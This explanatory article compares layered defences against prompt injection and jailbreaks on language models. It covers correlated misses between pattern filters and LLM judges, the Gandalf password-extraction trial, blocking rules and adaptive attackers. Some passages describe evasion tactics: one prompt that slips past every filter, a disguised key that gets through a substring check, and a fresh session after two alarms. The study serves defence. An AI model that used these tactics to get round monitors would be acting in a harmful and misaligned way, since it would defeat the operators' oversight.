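Yang converts these results into a number of independent layers. If $P$ is the share that both filters miss and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

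$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Two independent filters would score 2. The pair of judges in the table scores 1.3, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent filter would. Across all pairings, two judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, while the pattern filter and a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1.

A filter's accuracy by itself poorly predicted how much it added to a combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the pattern filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. But the extra rules caught nothing that the original rules and a group of three judges together had missed. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions by itself, yet it caught a few that three judges had let through. An operator choosing a second filter should therefore test it on what the first one misses.

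The test probably overstates how well the pattern filter works. Its developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions and added rules after finding gaps with some of another 630. On the remaining 189, it missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. Yang also tried a separate collection from a third party, on which every filter missed most of the bad actions. There, the misses of the pattern filter and the judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody was trying to beat the filters, either, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

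### Why failures coincide

Software engineers assumed that failures would be independent long before these filters existed. In the late 1970s, some proposed having several people write the same program separately and having the system use the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

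Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were instructed not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

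The students made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three programs failed on average 4 times in 100,000, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. Redundancy helped a lot, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The reply also cites a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which again found that failures were not independent.

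Filters for language models may share their hard cases too. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is easy to attack. They first ran the same attack program several times on the unprotected model. The runs succeeded on largely the same forbidden requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. They then attacked the model with one safeguard at a time. The strongest safeguard blocked nearly everything. Among the other six, the correlation between the requests that got past one safeguard and those that got past another ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

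The safeguards seemed to fail together about as much as two runs with no safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell by 71%. Two filters can therefore appear to share a weakness when the model is simply more likely to comply on some subjects.

### One prompt that passes both

These correlations don't answer the question in the 10% example, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's program adjusted its prompts to each safeguard. An attacker might get past the confectioner's pattern filter with one wording and past the classifier with another, even though each safeguard would have blocked the wording that got past the other. Both would then have failed on the same forbidden subject, but a service using both would still block these two prompts.

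An adaptive attacker, though, can keep looking. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the sets of prompts that the two filters miss, and $H$ the set of prompts that would get the attacker what they want from the model. The attacker needs a single prompt in

$$M_1 \cap M_2 \cap H$$

A joint miss rate is the share of attacks in an existing collection that get past both the pattern filter and the learned classifier. It doesn't measure how hard it is to find a new attack that does the same.

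These figures assume, in the defender's favor, that attackers learn nothing and each attempt is an independent draw. With one filter that misses 10% of attacks, an attacker needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of getting something through. The number rises to 49 with two filters that jointly miss 6%, and to 299 with two independent filters that each miss 10%. Layering makes the attack take up to about ten times as long, but a program can make 299 attempts very quickly.

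How much a pattern filter limits an attacker depends on what is on its list. A question that hides the confectioner's secret topic well enough to fool the classifier probably doesn't contain the words "Project Marzipan", so listing that phrase hardly hinders an attacker who can already write such questions. Listing the 20-character key helps more, because the filter then blocks every answer that contains the key in plain form. The attacker has to disguise the key, and the classifier can try to detect the disguise.

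Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked their safeguards together. Multiplying or intersecting the results for single safeguards predicted the outcome poorly. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model answers, which changes what the later ones judge. In every comparison precise enough to tell, attacks on the assembled system succeeded more often than the single results implied. The same approach predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, but a refusal rate of 83% would be unacceptable in most products.

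One learned classifier cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%, while the other six safeguards, each tested alone, left it between 65% and 75%. A different kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier. The experiment can't show whether a pattern filter would have helped, because the safeguard most like one, a simple check for strange-looking text, never blocked an attack.

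### The Gandalf trial

Gandalf is an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a randomised trial that combined both kinds of filter. Over five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player to one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a chatbot that talks only about wizards.

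After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order:

- The substring check was a pattern filter that blocked any answer containing the password. It also screened messages by keyword. The general chatbot, for example, refused any message with the word "password" or "secret" in it.
- The language-model checker received the player's message and the answer, and judged whether the player was succeeding.
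- The strong prompt was a long set of instructions that told the model to protect the password. It isn't a filter, because it works by changing how the model behaves.

Players who beat all three defenses then faced them together at a final level, which blocked a message if any defense flagged it. The table gives the share of sessions in which the attacker failed, with the range across the three models.

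| Defence | General chatbot | Summariser | Wizard chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring check | 43–66% | 55–64% | 41–48% |
| Language-model checker | 15–56% | 43–88% | 34–75% |
| Strong prompt | 82–93% | 80–99% | 58–91% |
| All three | 78–100% | 58–83% | 78–88% |

The first three rows are not a fair ranking. Pfister and colleagues warn that they put more work into the strong prompt than into the checker. The checker also used the same model as the chatbot it checked, and they think a trick that worked on one often worked on the other. For the first three weeks, a bug left a second, false password in the general chatbot's strong prompt, much like the decoys in the SaTML contest, though they doubt it made much difference.

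The combined level, in the last row, looks no better than the strong prompt alone because only the most successful players reached it, and they had all already beaten each defence separately. Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9% of these players beat the combined level with the general chatbot, 6.3% with the summariser and 6.4% with the wizard chatbot.

These percentages seem inconsistent with the table, which implies success rates of up to 42% for the combined level. Each percentage is the number of players who beat that level divided by the number who had beaten the three single defences, so the denominator may include people who stopped playing before they tried the combined level. Both sets of figures are imprecise because few players reached that level.

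With the general chatbot and GPT-4, successful players sent an average of 87 prompts to beat all three defenses together, compared with 16 for the substring check alone, 14 for the checker alone and 34 for the strong prompt alone.

Pfister and colleagues tested which defences caught which attacks by sending the last prompt of each session with the two chatbots to all three single defences. They left out duplicates and attacks that a one-line instruction could stop. Only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three defences, but 87% were blocked by at least one. Pfister and colleagues conclude that the defences catch different attacks.

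The low overlap is partly a result of how they chose the prompts. Many came from players who had just beaten one of the defences. That defence would usually miss the same prompt again, so the prompt couldn't count among those that all three blocked. The more worrying result is that 13% of the prompts got past all three, although no player had written them to beat the combination. (Some of these may not have revealed the password, because a model can give a useless answer without refusing.)

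### Choosing when to block

The combined level blocked a message when any defence objected, but other rules are possible. Pfister and colleagues score each rule with a weight $\lambda$ for how much the operator cares about legitimate users:

$$V = (1-\lambda) \times \text{share of attacks blocked} + \lambda \times \text{share of legitimate requests allowed}$$

Three defences can give eight combinations of verdicts, and each combination can lead to blocking or allowing a request. That makes $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, few enough to try them all. The rules were also tested on legitimate requests, 60 awkward ones written for the purpose, such as a request for tips on protecting a password. Blocking when any defence objected stopped 87% of attacks and allowed 62% of the legitimate requests. Blocking only when all three objected stopped 15% of attacks and allowed 99% of the legitimate requests.

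| Weight on legitimate users | Score if any objection blocks | Score if all must object | Score of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

With a weight of 75% on users, the best rule allows a request if only the substring check or only the language-model checker flags it. The reason to distrust the substring check is that it wrongly blocks more requests than the other two defenses. With GPT-4, it wrongly blocked 26% of the awkward requests, while the checker and the strong prompt each blocked 3.5%. On 1,000 ordinary requests, the rates were 3.4% for the substring check, 0.5% for the checker and 0.2% for the strong prompt.

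Pfister and colleagues attribute the extra false positives on ordinary requests to the check on players' messages. A filter that listed only the password would have avoided most of them, but not all, because the passwords were English words. A chatbot in the trial once used one of them, "impeccable", to praise a band. An operator who combines both kinds of filter could let the pattern filter block exact secrets by itself, and treat a keyword match only as a reason to look more closely.

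The gain from the best rule will probably be smaller in practice, because Pfister and colleagues seem to have chosen the rule and scored it on the same data. With only 60 legitimate requests, a few odd ones can change which of the 256 rules scores best.

### Ending a session after three alarms

A layered defence that misses the successful prompt may still have caught the attacker's earlier attempts. Pfister and colleagues looked at game sessions in which the winning prompt got past all three defences, and ran the player's other prompts through the same defences. Ending each session at the third alarm would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

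Ending sessions also affects honest users who trigger false alarms. If each of a user's $L$ messages has an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, and the session ends at alarm number $T$, the chance of being cut off is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \binom{L}{k} p^k (1-p)^{L-k}$$

Someone who sends 20 messages at a false-positive rate of 2% has a 0.7% chance of losing the session at the third alarm. At a rate of 30%, roughly that of the combined level on the awkward requests, the chance is 96%. False alarms also tend to come in runs. Someone who spends an afternoon writing advice about passwords will trigger the same keyword repeatedly, so the formula underestimates the chance of losing the session in such cases.

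The 75% figure is probably too high for attackers who know about the limit. The players in the trial had no reason to avoid alarms, but a real attacker could send fewer careless prompts or start a new session after two alarms. An operator can make the second tactic less effective by counting alarms per account instead of per session.

### Attackers with more time than Gandalf's players

Nasr and colleagues are much less optimistic about layering. They argue that adding detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, and report that their attacks still worked when they combined several. This claim is less well supported than their results for single defences, because they describe their experiments as testing each defence in isolation. All the detectors they discuss were also learned classifiers, and three of the four had the same basic design. Yang's results for pairs of judges suggest that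 such detectors would miss many of the same attacks.

But they also give a reason to expect that a more varied set of filters would struggle. Many of their successful prompt injections looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real ones. A pattern filter has the same problem, because the attacker's text need not contain anything that an operator could block without also blocking legitimate requests. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, reached a 71% attack success rate against a layered pipeline of learned classifiers. They advise operators to hide which filter blocked a request, keep their filters private and make them unlike any public model.

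These findings are compatible with Gandalf's, mainly because the researchers count different things. Pfister and colleagues measured how many players got through. Nasr and colleagues asked whether anybody could get through, given a lot of computing power and time. If each skilled player has a 2.9% chance of beating the combined level, and a hundred of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

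$$1 - 0.971^{100} \approx 95\%$$

Gandalf's combined level therefore also failed by the measure Nasr and colleagues use, as did every defence in the SaTML contest, including those that combined two filters. The attackers also differed in persistence, since Gandalf's players took part for fun and could stop when they got bored, while Nasr and colleagues' search program could make hundreds of attempts at each target.

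Which measure matters to an operator depends on how the harm spreads. If one customer gets the confectioner's secret out of the assistant and posts it online, it makes no difference that the filters stopped everyone else. But each spammer who wants the assistant to write spam needs a bypass that works for them, so filters that stop nineteen out of twenty prevent most of the harm, at least until someone publishes a method that the others can copy. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are worth having here because they stop some unskilled and opportunistic attackers.
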